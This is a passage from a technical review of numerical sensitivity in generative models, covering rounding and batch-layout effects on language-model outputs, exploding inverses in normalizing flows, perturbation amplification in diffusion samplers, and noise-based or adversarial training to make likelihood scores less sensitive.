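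As the input moved in tiny steps, the output stayed constant for long stretches and then jumped. Islam and colleagues divided each change in output by the size of the step. The median ratio was zero, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. The means are large because even a small jump is divided by a much smaller step. For example, a jump of 0.0001 divided by a step of 10⁻¹¹ gives ten million. The largest movement away from the starting state was between 0.0001 and 0.015, and the gap between the top two logits averaged more than 0.5.

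Rounding can change a language model's top-ranked token when the two highest logits are nearly equal. Islam and colleagues altered the prompt "The capital of France is" until two tokens had almost equal logits, then tested a fine grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸. The top-ranked token differed between 15% and 16% of neighbouring grid points, in an irregular pattern. Because the researchers constructed this near-tie, the rate does not measure how often ordinary text comes close enough to a tie for rounding to matter.

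Running the model in 32-bit or 64-bit precision moved the regimes to smaller changes but did not remove them. Higher precision should still make flips rarer, because fewer pairs of logits will be close enough for the smaller rounding errors to reverse their order.

### Feedback loops and batch layout

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, asked when rounding differences grow and when they fade. The October 2026 study uses an artificial loop. A language model reads a fixed prompt followed by one input vector and predicts the next token. Instead of choosing a token, the loop averages the vectors of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back in place of the previous vector:

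$$x_{n+1} = \sum_k p_k(x_n)\,e_k$$

Here eₖ is the vector of token k and pₖ its probability. The prompt never grows, and no discrete choice interrupts the loop. Depending on the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the tokens, and on a constant vector added inside the network, the loop either settles into a repeating cycle or keeps changing chaotically. In a chaotic loop, a small difference d₀ grows on average as

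$$d_n \approx d_0 e^{\lambda n}$$

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. With λ = 0.3, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 0.01 after about 107 steps. In a periodic loop, λ is negative and small differences usually fade.

Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit precision, changing only the batch layout (how the processor groups the calculations). The two runs separated by more than 1% of the size of the vectors in 190 of the chaotic pairs, while 182 of the periodic pairs stayed within that limit for all 1,500 steps. The most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 chaotic pairs and 7 periodic ones. All runs repeated with the same layout were identical, so the change in layout caused the differences.

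These results come from a model with half a billion parameters. Smaller tests on models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters gave the same pattern. All 68 chaotic pairs separated, but only 1 of the 68 periodic pairs did. This contrast depends on high numerical precision. In bfloat16, almost all pairs, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps.

The loop differs from ordinary generation, so its separation rates don't predict how often a chatbot's answer will change. Jones measured how often answers change directly, by having Qwen2.5-7B answer 256 school mathematics problems once in batches of 16 and once in batches of 8. With ordinary greedy decoding, 6 of the 256 answers (2.3%) changed. With Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds averaged vectors back as the context grows, 21% changed.

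Three reasoning models that sampled their tokens changed between 10% and 22% of their answers. All 132 changes occurred on problems where at least one run had reached its length limit, and none occurred in the 477 cases where both runs finished. Much of the effect may therefore come from answers being cut off at different points. With a longer limit, one model still changed 17% of its sampled answers on 128 problems, so the cause remains uncertain.

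Another experiment separates errors that accumulate from errors that occur at a single step. Jones ran additions with a simple version of Soft Thinking and, before every step, replaced the model's stored state with one from a reference run. Each step still had its own rounding error, but the error could not carry over to the next step. The share of changed answers fell from 47% to 0.8% in one model and from 41% to zero in another. Restoring the true pixels after each predicted pixel would similarly help test Li and Kluger's explanation of poor image samples.

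### What batch-invariant computation fixes

Batch-invariant programs add the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever other requests share the processor, so batch layout doesn't change the result. On the same hardware and software, greedy decoding should then give the same text whether the server is busy or idle, provided no other part of the calculation varies.

Batch invariance doesn't make the model less sensitive. As Jones points out, a different graphics processor can introduce another small difference, which will grow at the same rate along a chaotic path. A new software version or number format can do the same. A typo or an alternative tokenization has the same effect as before, since batch invariance affects only how the computer adds numbers.

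To find the source of a difference, a tester should first repeat the run with nothing changed, including the batch layout. If the outputs differ, some source of variation is uncontrolled. Once the outputs match, the tester can change the batch layout, precision and hardware one at a time. For each change, it helps to record the first token that differs, the gap between the top two logits at that point, and whether the final answer changed. Scoring one fixed text under each setting shows whether the probabilities changed or only the choice between tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

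## Disturbing the states of flows and diffusion samplers

Rounding changes a language model's text by switching which of two tokens is selected. Flows and diffusion models don't select tokens but turn noise into an image through a series of continuous states, and each step can amplify or reduce errors from earlier steps.

### The round-trip test for flows

A flow f maps an image x to a code, and its inverse maps the code back to the image. The round-trip test does both and measures the distance between the original and the result:

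$$e(x) = \left\| x - f^{-1}(f(x)) \right\|$$

In exact arithmetic this distance is always zero. On a computer, both passes introduce rounding errors, and the inverse can magnify those from the forward pass.

Glow and many other flows rely on affine coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves x₁ unchanged and uses it to compute a scale s and a shift t for x₂. The second formula is the inverse:

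$$y_2 = s(x_1)\,x_2 + t(x_1), \qquad x_2 = \frac{y_2 - t(x_1)}{s(x_1)}$$

The inverse divides by the scale, so a small scale magnifies any error in y₂. Suppose the scale is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, and y₂ has an error of 0.0000001, roughly the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1. Inversion increases this error to about 0.002. Inverting two such layers that act on the same value increases the original error to about 48, although the pixel values may only run from 0 to 1. The error can also spread to other values, because the next layers compute their scales and shifts from the wrong values.

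In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021) call this an exploding inverse and prove that no single limit on the magnification holds for all inputs to an affine layer. Additive coupling layers, which shift x₂ without scaling it, do have such a limit.

A tester can run the round trip as follows:

1. Use the numerical precision that the evaluator uses for scoring.
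2. Test clean images, their perturbed copies and any unfamiliar images the model will have to score.
3. Generate images from random codes as well, and check them for infinite or undefined pixels.
4. Report the share of infinite or undefined results separately from the average error of the rest.
5. Repeat the failures in 64-bit precision. If rounding is the cause, the error should shrink sharply or disappear.

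### Where the inverse fails

Behrmann and colleagues tested a Glow model and a Residual Flow, both already trained on CIFAR-10. Each layer of a Residual Flow adds a limited correction to its input, and the model computes the inverse by repeated approximation. The tests used 10,000 images from each unfamiliar source.

| Images | Glow, infinite error | Glow, average error of the rest | Residual Flow, average error |
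|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0.0072 |
| Random two-valued noise | 100% | – | 0.0019 |

The Residual Flow never produced an infinite error. Its error on CIFAR-10 was about 460 times Glow's, but this may be because the approximation stopped too early. In another experiment, Behrmann and colleagues found that visible errors in a Residual Flow disappeared when they let the approximation converge.

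They recommend Residual Flows partly because there is a proven bound on how much the inverse can magnify an error. The bound may be too loose to be useful. If the correction in each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 0.98, the bound allows the inverse of one layer to magnify an error up to 50 times, and the combined bound for 48 layers exceeds 10⁸¹. The measured errors are better evidence of stability.

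Glow inverted house numbers as accurately as CIFAR-10 images, so an exploding inverse does not explain why it gives house numbers higher likelihood. However, Glow failed to invert any image of uniform noise, which is more of a concern for the attack in which Pope and colleagues started from random pixels and lowered their NLL. Such an experiment should include a round-trip test.

Failures can also occur close to the training data. Maximum-likelihood training discourages very small scales because they lower the log-density, but it does so only at the training images. Behrmann and colleagues searched the dequantization cubes around CelebA training images for the points with the largest round-trip error. The reconstructions became undefined for two affine flows, including one with scales restricted to between 0.5 and 1. Uniform dequantization makes every point in a cube equally likely, so these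 points were valid training inputs, although random noise might rarely land on them.

Such failures did not show up in the average likelihood. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, an additive flow scored 3.55 bits per dimension on test images, an ordinary affine flow 3.51, and an affine flow with restricted scales 3.50. Only the ordinary affine flow was unstable on its own samples.

### What a failed round trip means for the score

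The change-of-variables formula requires f to have an inverse. Behrmann and colleagues conclude that the formula does not apply where the computed inverse fails, so the likelihood there is meaningless. In a two-dimensional example, an affine flow returned undefined densities outside the region of its training data.

But even when the round trip fails, the score may still be accurate for the flow that exact arithmetic would produce. Scoring uses only the forward pass, in which a scale of e⁻¹⁰ adds −10 nats to the log-density, which a computer handles easily. The score does not describe the program that generates the samples, however, because that program cannot recover the image from its code. A tester should report scores separately for images that fail the round trip, since silently dropping them would make the model look more stable.

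### Artefacts in restored photographs

A conditional flow can restore a damaged photograph by taking it as an extra input and turning random codes into different possible restorations. The scales in the flow's affine layers depend on the photograph, so an unusual photograph can make a scale very small even when the code is ordinary.

Hong, Park and Chun (2022) tested two models in *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, one that enlarges photographs and one that brightens dark ones. They generated ten restorations of each test photograph. The table gives the share of photographs with an infinite pixel value in at least one restoration. DIV2K and LOL contain photographs from the same sources as the training data.

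| Task and test photographs | Original model | Scale kept above 0.1 | Spline layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold enlargement, DIV2K | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Eightfold enlargement, DIV2K | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourfold enlargement, Enhanced Urban100 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Brightening, LOL | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Brightening, VE-LOL | 22% | 13% | 0% |

The failures on DIV2K and LOL show that a photograph can look ordinary to a person and still cause an exploding inverse. Hong and colleagues measured how far each photograph's internal features lay from those of the training photographs. In the enlargement model, patches with more unusual features tended to produce more wrong pixels. This is only a correlation, but an experiment with a small two-dimensional flow supports the idea that unusual inputs contribute to the failures. When they shifted the flow's conditional input away from the training data, the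 variance of its internal states grew more than 10,000-fold at one affine layer.

Keeping the scale above 0.1 still allows each layer to magnify an error tenfold, so eight layers acting on the same value could magnify it 100 million times. In the enlargement model, this limit removed the infinite pixels but left visible artefacts, which a count of infinite pixels would have missed. Replacing the affine layers with splines, which barely rescale extreme values, removed the artefacts too. This is good evidence that the affine layers caused them, though training with splines took about twice as long.

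### Perturbing a diffusion sampler

A deterministic diffusion sampler solves the probability-flow ODE from noise to image, so each starting noise z leads to one image G(z). A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise along the way, and its image depends on those draws too. The same test works for both:

1. Save the starting noise and, for a stochastic sampler, every later noise draw. Generate the image twice and check that the copies match.
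2. Perturb the starting noise or a state partway through. Try several sizes and many random directions.
3. Finish sampling with the same steps, prompt and saved noise.
4. Record the distance between the perturbed and original states after every step.
5. Plot the final distance against the size of the perturbation. For each size, also plot the distance against time.
6. As a control, measure the distance between images generated from unrelated starting noise.

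Simply adding a random perturbation to the starting noise increases its typical length, so the sampler begins from an unusual point. Mixing the noise with an independent draw n avoids this:

$$z' = \sqrt{1-r^2}\,z + r\,n$$

The mixture has the same distribution as z, and r sets the size of the change.

For small perturbations, the final distance should grow in proportion to the size. The curve may flatten at very small sizes, where rounding errors dominate, and bend at large sizes, where the image changes in a more complicated way. The slope of the straight part is the amplification factor:

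$$A(z,u) = \frac{\|J_G(z)\,u\|}{\|u\|}$$

Here J_G is the Jacobian of the whole sampling map and u is the direction of the perturbation. A factor of 3 means a tiny change in the starting noise produces a change three times as large in the finished image. The largest factor over all directions is the largest singular value of J_G, and testing random directions is unlikely to find it.

In *Instability in Diffusion ODEs*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) call a sampler unstable at z if the factor exceeds 1 in any direction. This threshold is low, and whether a sampler exceeds it depends on the units of the image. Suppose the average brightness of 32 × 32 colour images has a standard deviation of 0.1. The images then have a standard deviation of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, in Euclidean distance along the direction in which all 3,072 values increase equally. The starting noise has a standard deviation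 of 1 in every direction, so even a perfect deterministic sampler must amplify some perturbations at least 5.5-fold.

### Sparse distributions and failed reconstructions

Zhang and colleagues attribute large amplification to sparsity. In their account, a diffusion model puts most of its probability in small, scattered regions, with almost none in between. A deterministic sampler preserves probability, so if it maps a region of noise to images of much lower density, it has to spread that region over a larger volume. The product of the singular values σᵢ of J_G gives the change in volume:

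$$\prod_i \sigma_i = \frac{p_{\text{noise}}(z)}{p_{\text{model}}(G(z))}$$

A real photograph may fall into one of the nearly empty regions, where the sampler has to stretch space a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of instability approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, but these assumptions fit photographs poorly. They assume that the density of real images near the training data stays within a fixed multiple of the lowest density anywhere, regardless of the number of dimensions. On CIFAR-10, van den Oord and colleagues' model averages 3 bits per dimension, while a uniform distribution over all possible images gives 8. The model's highest and lowest probabilities must therefore differ by a factor of at least 2¹⁵³⁶⁰, and this factor should grow with image size.

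For images to which the model assigns high likelihood, the volume formula predicts contraction. Suppose an image scores 3.00 bits per dimension, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Its log-density is then 5 bits per dimension, compared with about −2.05 for typical starting noise, so the geometric mean of the singular values is 2⁻⁷·⁰⁵, or about 1/130. Perturbations can still grow in some directions, but shrinkage in the others outweighs this growth.

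The reconstruction experiments, which are the diffusion version of the round-trip test, give more direct evidence of amplification. Zhang and colleagues ran the probability-flow ODE from an image to noise and back, using 500 steps each way, and measured the reconstruction error. They then slightly perturbed the recovered noise and generated the image again to estimate the amplification factor.

On 100 MSCOCO photographs, Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, had larger reconstruction errors where the factor was larger. The same correlation appeared with a more accurate solver in two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in FLUX.1-dev, another text-to-image model. This fits the idea that the sampler amplifies small solver errors in the recovered noise.

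A correlation across photographs could have other explanations, though. Some photographs may be harder to convert into noise accurately and also lie where amplification is high. A closer test would keep the photograph fixed and increase the number of steps only when converting it into noise. The error in the recovered noise should then fall, and the reconstruction error should fall by the predicted factor.

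### The sensitivity equation

The amplification factor compares the beginning and end of sampling. A sensitivity equation also tracks the change in between. Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, derived one to predict how samples would change after a small change in the training data. Let v be the sampler's velocity, z_s its state at time s and η the share of new data in the training mixture. The change in the state per unit of η, written ψ, follows

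$$\frac{d\psi}{ds} = \frac{\partial v}{\partial \eta} + J_v(z_s)\,\psi$$

The first term is the change the altered velocity introduces at that moment. The second term carries forward the change accumulated so far, which the Jacobian of v stretches or shrinks.

If a tester perturbs the state but not the model, the first term is zero and ψ starts as the perturbation. Solving the equation along the sampling path then gives the amplification factor for that direction without generating a second image. With a stochastic sampler, the equation keeps the same form if the random draws stay fixed and the noise strength doesn't depend on the state. The sampler's drift, the non-random part of its motion, replaces v.

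Scarvelis and Solomon tested their predictions by training models on CelebA with and without 10% new data, photographs matching the description "a photo of an old man". They generated images from the same starting noise with both models and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The median correlation was 0.46 on CelebA and 0.31 on handwritten digits, where the new data were characters from printed typefaces. When they fine-tuned the original models on the new images alone, the correlations rose to 0.66 and 0.51.

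The predictions are therefore informative but coarse. The equation is exact only for infinitesimal changes, and a 10% change in the data is large. The equation also assumes that training finds the best possible network. These experiments test both terms together, so they don't show how accurately the second term predicts the effect of a perturbed state.

### Whether later steps correct earlier errors

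How far a diffusion sampler can correct earlier errors, as Li and Kluger expect it to, depends partly on whether it is deterministic.

A deterministic sampler cannot completely erase an error, because the probability-flow ODE is invertible. Two different states may become very close, but they never merge. A stochastic sampler can reduce the error much further, because fresh noise gradually replaces information from earlier states.

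Gaussian data give an idea of the difference. Suppose a state is a mixture ax + bn of a finished image x and standard noise n, with a² + b² = 1. Along a direction in which the images have standard deviation σ, exact samplers multiply a perturbation of the state by

$$g_{\text{deterministic}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{a^2\sigma^2+b^2}}, \qquad g_{\text{stochastic}} = a\,g_{\text{deterministic}}^2$$

The table gives the factors for a perturbation at the start, where a is 0.006, and for one halfway through, where a and b are both about 0.71.

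| Standard deviation of the images | Start, deterministic | Start, stochastic | Halfway, deterministic | Halfway, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00006 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The stochastic sampler almost removes an early perturbation in the two narrower directions, while the deterministic sampler shrinks it only in the narrowest. Both samplers therefore reduce errors that move an image off a thin surface of data, but errors along the surface can survive or grow. Late errors also persist. When b is 0.01, neither sampler removes more than about 1% of the perturbation in any of the three directions.

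These figures assume a perfect network and very small steps. Zhang and colleagues tested only deterministic sampling, and Scarvelis and Solomon used stochastic sampling only on synthetic data. The advantage of stochastic sampling in trained image models is therefore a prediction for the perturbation test to check. *DRIFT* reports successful attacks on early flow-matching steps, which is a reason for caution about Li and Kluger's claim, but the attacks used worst-case changes, which are harder to correct than random errors.

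### Stable samplers with sensitive likelihoods

The likelihood calculation runs a deterministic sampler's map in reverse, so it stretches perturbations along any direction that the sampler shrinks, and the likelihood can be sensitive even when the sampler is stable. In the Gaussian case, suppose the images have a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction. The sampler shrinks a perturbation of the starting noise along that direction to a tenth of its size. Moving the mean image by 1 along the same direction moves its code by 10, which raises the NLL by 10²/2 = 50 nats.

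If the standard deviation is 10 instead, the sampler magnifies a perturbation tenfold, but moving the average image by 1 raises the NLL by only 0.005 nats. An exploding inverse is an extreme case. With a scale of e⁻¹⁰, changing the image barely changes the flow's code, but generation magnifies a change in the code about 22,000 times.

A sample can even move from one cluster of the data to another without any change in its likelihood. Suppose the data are single numbers, half from a cluster around −10 and half from a cluster around 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A deterministic sampler keeps numbers in order, so it maps negative starting noise to the cluster around −10 and positive noise to the one around 10. Starting noise of −0.01 produces −8.8, and 0.01 produces 8.8. The sample moves about 880 times as far as the noise, but its likelihood is exactly the same.

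## Training for lower sensitivity and what it costs

Retraining can make a model's score less sensitive to small perturbations, but this does not always make the model better. A model that gives every 8-bit image the same probability scores 8.00 bits per dimension with or without one-bit noise (apart from values pushed out of range), so it passes the test even though it is useless. When retraining narrows the gap between clean and noisy scores, the tester has to find out how much of the change comes from a better noisy score and how much from a worse clean one.

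In principle, a model can learn to fit noisy images with almost no increase in its NLL on clean ones. Suppose a model averages the probabilities that a perfect model of clean images and a perfect model of noisy images give to each image. The average is at least half of either probability, so its NLL is at most 1 bit higher than either model's. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1 bit is 0.0003 bits per dimension. The much larger increases reported below therefore come from the networks and training methods, and a better method could avoid most of them.

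### Noise-conditional maximum likelihood

Li and Kluger train one network at many noise levels and tell it which level it is seeing:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t}\left[\log p_\theta(x_t \mid t)\right]$$

Here t is the noise level and x_t is a training image with that much noise. Training and scoring work as follows:

1. Draw a noise level between zero and a maximum, with every level equally likely. At the maximum, the pixel differences have a standard deviation of about 10 grey levels.
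2. Add Gaussian noise of that level to a training image.
3. Give the network the noisy image and the level, and adjust its weights to raise the log-likelihood.
4. After training, set the level to zero to score an image.

A network with unlimited capacity could treat each level as a separate problem, so its score at level zero would be no less sensitive than after ordinary training. Li and Kluger suggest that a real network's limited capacity forces it to share what it learns between levels. The way they draw the levels may also reduce sensitivity at level zero. If the levels come from a continuous range, training almost never uses exactly zero, so the network's behaviour there depends on what it learned at slightly higher levels.

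The next table gives bits per dimension for four versions of the same network, a PixelCNN++ with added attention layers. The three noise schedules differ in how quickly the noise grows with t. In the variance-exploding schedule, the noise grows slowly at first, so much of the network's training is on nearly clean images. In the variance-preserving schedule, it grows fastest at the start.

| Training | CIFAR-10, π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 | CelebA, π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
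|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 3.83 | 3.99 | 2.25 | 3.72 | 4.35 |
| Variance-exploding | 2.87 | 3.75 | 3.95 | 2.22 | 3.63 | 4.21 |
| Sub-variance-preserving | 2.95 | 3.69 | 3.94 | 2.31 | 3.44 | 3.98 |
| Variance-preserving | 3.20 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 2.48 | 3.14 | 3.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the variance-preserving version narrows the gap between π = 0 and π = 1 from 1.08 to 0.71 bits per dimension. Of this 0.37-bit reduction, 0.29 comes from a worse clean score and only 0.08 from a better noisy one. Over a whole image, the clean score is about 890 bits worse and the noisy score about 250 bits better. The trade-off is better at π = 0.5, where the noisy score improves by 0.21 bits per dimension.

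The variance-exploding version improves both the clean score and the π = 1 score by 0.04 bits. Its gap stays at 1.08, so a tester who looked only at the gap would miss the improvement.

The variance-preserving version helps much more on the faces in CelebA, where it improves the score at π = 1 by 0.68 bits and worsens the clean score by 0.23. Its noisy score is still too high for a correct model of the noisy images. The best clean score in the table is 2.22, which gives an entropy bound of 3.22 at π = 1. The variance-preserving version's score exceeds this bound by 0.45 bits, compared with 1.13 for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, where the bound is 3.35, the excess falls only from 0.64 to 0.56. Li and Kluger call their models "by no means robust".

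On ImageNet-64, all three schedules improve the scores at every noise setting, including the clean one, where the variance-exploding schedule lowers the score from 3.49 to 3.32. Part of this gain may come from a weak control. The original PixelCNN++ used a rate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. Li and Kluger lowered the rate to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, because noise also limits overfitting, and set it to zero on ImageNet-64 and CelebA. They appear to have used the same rates for ordinary training, which has no added noise to make up for the reduced dropout. A fair comparison would tune dropout separately for the control.

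Scoring at a higher noise level reduces the sensitivity further. Li and Kluger found that the effect of one-bit noise largely disappears when the training noise moves each pixel by about one step on average. The score then describes noisy images, which may be acceptable for an anomaly detector but not for lossless compression.

Averaging the probabilities at K levels would avoid having to choose one:

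$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(x \mid t_k)$$

Its NLL exceeds that of the best single level by at most log₂ K bits per image, or 4 bits for 16 levels. Scoring takes K times as long, and the network has to return probabilities of integer-valued images at every level. Li and Kluger don't report such a score, but a tester who already has a noise-conditional model could compute it without retraining.

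The variance-preserving schedule has the worst clean CIFAR-10 score but the best samples, with an FID of 12.09, compared with 23.42 for the sub-variance-preserving schedule, 32.71 for the variance-exploding one and 46.72 for ordinary training. Part of the improvement over ordinary training may come from the noise-trained models' different sampler, which refines a noisy image by following the gradient of the log-density back towards noise level zero. Measuring the FID of the same noise-trained networks when sampled directly at level zero would separate the effect of training from that of the sampler. Li and Kluger describe that way of sampling as unstable but give no FID for it.

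The refinement step needs a gradient with respect to pixel values, which models that treat those values as 256 separate categories don't provide. Jayaram and Thickstun (2021), in *Parallel and Flexible Sampling from Autoregressive Models via Langevin Dynamics*, solve this by fine-tuning an existing model to predict the next clean value from noisy earlier ones, then blurring the predicted probabilities with a Gaussian to get a smooth density with a simple formula. The fine-tuning does train with noise, although Li and Kluger state that the method does not. The method also requires a separate copy of the model for each noise level.

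### Distribution smoothing

Meng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Autoregressive Modeling with Distribution Smoothing*, use a single, much higher noise level and split the work between two models:

1. Add Gaussian noise to every training image. On CIFAR-10 its standard deviation is about 38 grey levels.
2. Train one PixelCNN++ on the noisy images x̃.
3. Train a second PixelCNN++ to predict the clean image x from its noisy copy.
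4. To generate an image, draw a noisy image from the first model and a clean version of it from the second.

The noisy image plays the part of the hidden code in a variational autoencoder, so the pair has an evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(\tilde{x} \mid x)}\left[\log p(\tilde{x}) + \log p(x \mid \tilde{x}) - \log q(\tilde{x} \mid x)\right]$$

The noise distribution q is fixed, so training each model separately by maximum likelihood also maximizes the bound.

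Meng and colleagues show why training on noisy images makes a density less sensitive. When the noise is small, this training minimizes the clean NLL plus half the noise variance times the curvature of the NLL summed over all pixel values. The second term is the average rise in NLL that a random-noise test measures.

At higher noise levels there is even a guarantee. If a density is the result of adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to any data at all, the curvature of its NLL is at most 1/σ² in every direction. Independent noise of variance s² can therefore raise the average NLL by at most

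$$\frac{D s^2}{2\sigma^2} \text{ nats}$$

For CIFAR-10 images with σ = 38 and s = 1, this is about 1.5 bits per image. Even a worst-case change of one grey level per value would lower the log-likelihood of a typical noisy image by no more than about 120 bits, compared with the 8,900 bits that Glow lost on clean images. The guarantee assumes a perfect model of the noisy images, and it covers only the first of the two models. The second has to predict exact pixel values, which can make the combined score as sensitive as before. Meng and colleagues report no scores for perturbed images, so their experiments measure only the effect on samples and on the likelihood of clean images.

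On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the FID of PixelCNN++ from 54.25 to 29.83, while the NLL on clean images went from 2.92 bits per dimension to an upper bound of 3.53. The difference is 0.61 bits per dimension, or about 1,870 bits per image, though some of it may come from the gap between the bound and the true NLL. Learning the amount of noise during training improved the likelihood but made the samples worse.

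Both stages contribute to the better samples. Instead of using the second model, one can denoise a sample in a single step with Tweedie's formula, which estimates the average clean image:

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(\tilde{x})$$

This gave an FID of 57.53, slightly worse than with no smoothing. An average of several plausible images may not be plausible. For example, if the clean data form two equal clusters around −0.3 and 0.3, the formula leaves a noisy value of 0 at 0, where there are hardly any data. Applying the same step to samples from an ordinary PixelCNN++ didn't improve them, so denoising alone doesn't explain the gain.

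### Mixed results from adding noise

Training with noise does not help every model. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Deep Generative Models*, tested two ways of training with Gaussian noise and then removing it. One uses Tweedie's formula, and the other gives the model the noise variance as an input, much as Li and Kluger do. Both improved performance only sporadically over training without noise, although there is a good theoretical reason to add noise, which stops the density from growing without limit when the data lie on a thin surface. Other remedies for such data worked better. The two large gains in FID on CIFAR-10 both come from networks based on PixelCNN++, so they may not carry over to other models.

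The amount of noise matters too. *From Core to Detail* (2026) trained flows on 28 × 28 face photographs with fresh Gaussian noise at every step. In a comparison of smaller models, the best samples came from an intermediate level:

| Standard deviation of the noise, in grey levels | FID |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 34.1 |
| 13 | 29.8 |
| 26 | 34.2 |

These samples keep only the most informative coordinates of the code, which also removes much of the noise that the flow has learned.

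Too little noise made the larger flows hard to train. With noise of 13 grey levels, one of eight runs diverged. At 2.6 levels, two of three did, and at about half a level, all three did. The other run at 2.6 levels overfitted, with an NLL 0.214 nats per value higher on new images than on training images, compared with a gap of 0.035 at 13 levels. All runs used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have prevented some of the failures. But too much noise hides any structure smaller than the noise.

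In small experiments on artificial data, preventing overfitting took less noise as the number of training points grew. A noise level that works for one dataset is therefore only a starting point for another, and a sweep of noise levels on the new dataset should include a run without added noise.

### Hybrid adversarial training for flows

None of these methods trains a model on worst-case perturbations. Adversarial training does, by running the search for the worst perturbation during training and fitting the model to the result. Pope and colleagues found that this made flows much worse on clean images, so they proposed a hybrid that uses clean and perturbed images in equal numbers:

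$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[L_\theta(x) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta)\right]$$

In training, the limit ε was eight grey levels per colour value and the search took ten steps. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step on the same images. With half the batch perturbed, an update therefore takes roughly six times the usual computation.

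The table shows Glow's average NLL, in bits per dimension, under the same attacks that raised the ordinary model's NLL to 27.0 on bedrooms and to millions on CIFAR-10.

| Limit in grey levels | CIFAR-10, adversarial only | CIFAR-10, hybrid | LSUN Bedroom, adversarial only | LSUN Bedroom, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
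| 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Ordinary training gives 3.4 bits per dimension on clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.4 on clean bedrooms. The hybrid's scores are worse by 0.2 and 0.5, a small loss in exchange for removing the extreme failures.

The hybrid model is still sensitive to the smallest attack. A change of one grey level raises its CIFAR-10 score by 1.1 bits per dimension, or about 3,400 bits per image. Increasing the limit from one level to eight adds only another 1.2 bits per dimension. The model seems to have learned clean and perturbed images as two separate kinds, like the average of two models described earlier. The score of the model trained only on perturbed images rises by just 0.2 bits per dimension at one level, because that model already scores clean images badly.

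Training on perturbed images can also make a model's samples worse. A flow that fit the hybrid training set perfectly would put perturbations into half of its samples. Pope and colleagues found that samples from a model trained on perturbed images act as attacks on an ordinary model. The table covers only attacks that make real images look improbable. A tester should also run the opposite attack, which makes abnormal images look probable, because a model that gives more probability to perturbed images may be easier to fool this way.

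Pope and colleagues prove a guarantee only for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Each round of training on perturbed images widens the Gaussian. Once its variance has grown by a factor c, a perturbation costs only 1/c as much as before, and the clean NLL has risen by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln c + \frac{1}{c} - 1\right) \text{ nats per value}$$

Halving the sensitivity raises the loss on clean inputs by 0.14 bits per dimension, and quartering it raises the loss by 0.46. Enough rounds of training can bring the sensitivity below any chosen threshold with high probability, but the loss on clean inputs then grows without limit.

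The proof does not apply to an attacker who adds one fixed perturbation to every image. Training on the perturbed images alone then only shifts the Gaussian's mean, and the same perturbation works again. In the earlier example with one thin direction, including the clean images solves this problem because the fitted Gaussian is then wide enough along that direction to cover both sets. The largest average loss from a fixed perturbation falls from 153,600 nats to about 15, while the clean NLL rises by only 8 bits per image. Hybrid training can reduce sensitivity with little increase in clean NLL when the model is steep in only a few directions.

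### Lipschitz limits for variational autoencoders

Adversarial training protects against the attacks it uses and perhaps against similar ones. Barrett and colleagues instead limit how fast the encoder's and decoder's outputs can change with their inputs, which gives a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain length. Their training still maximizes the evidence lower bound, but the designer fixes in advance the decoder's Lipschitz constant a, the encoder's Lipschitz constant b and the standard deviations σ of the encoder's noise.

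A perturbation of length d moves the centre of the codes by at most bd, and the decoder magnifies any change in the code at most a times. Together with the encoder noise, this limits the probability that the reconstruction moves by more than r:

$$P(\text{change} > r) \ \le\ \frac{a^2\left(b^2 d^2 + 4\|\sigma\|^2\right)}{r^2}$$

If the reconstruction has to stay within r with probability q, solving for d gives a safe length for every possible input:

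$$R \ \ge\ \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-q)\frac{r^2}{a^2} - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

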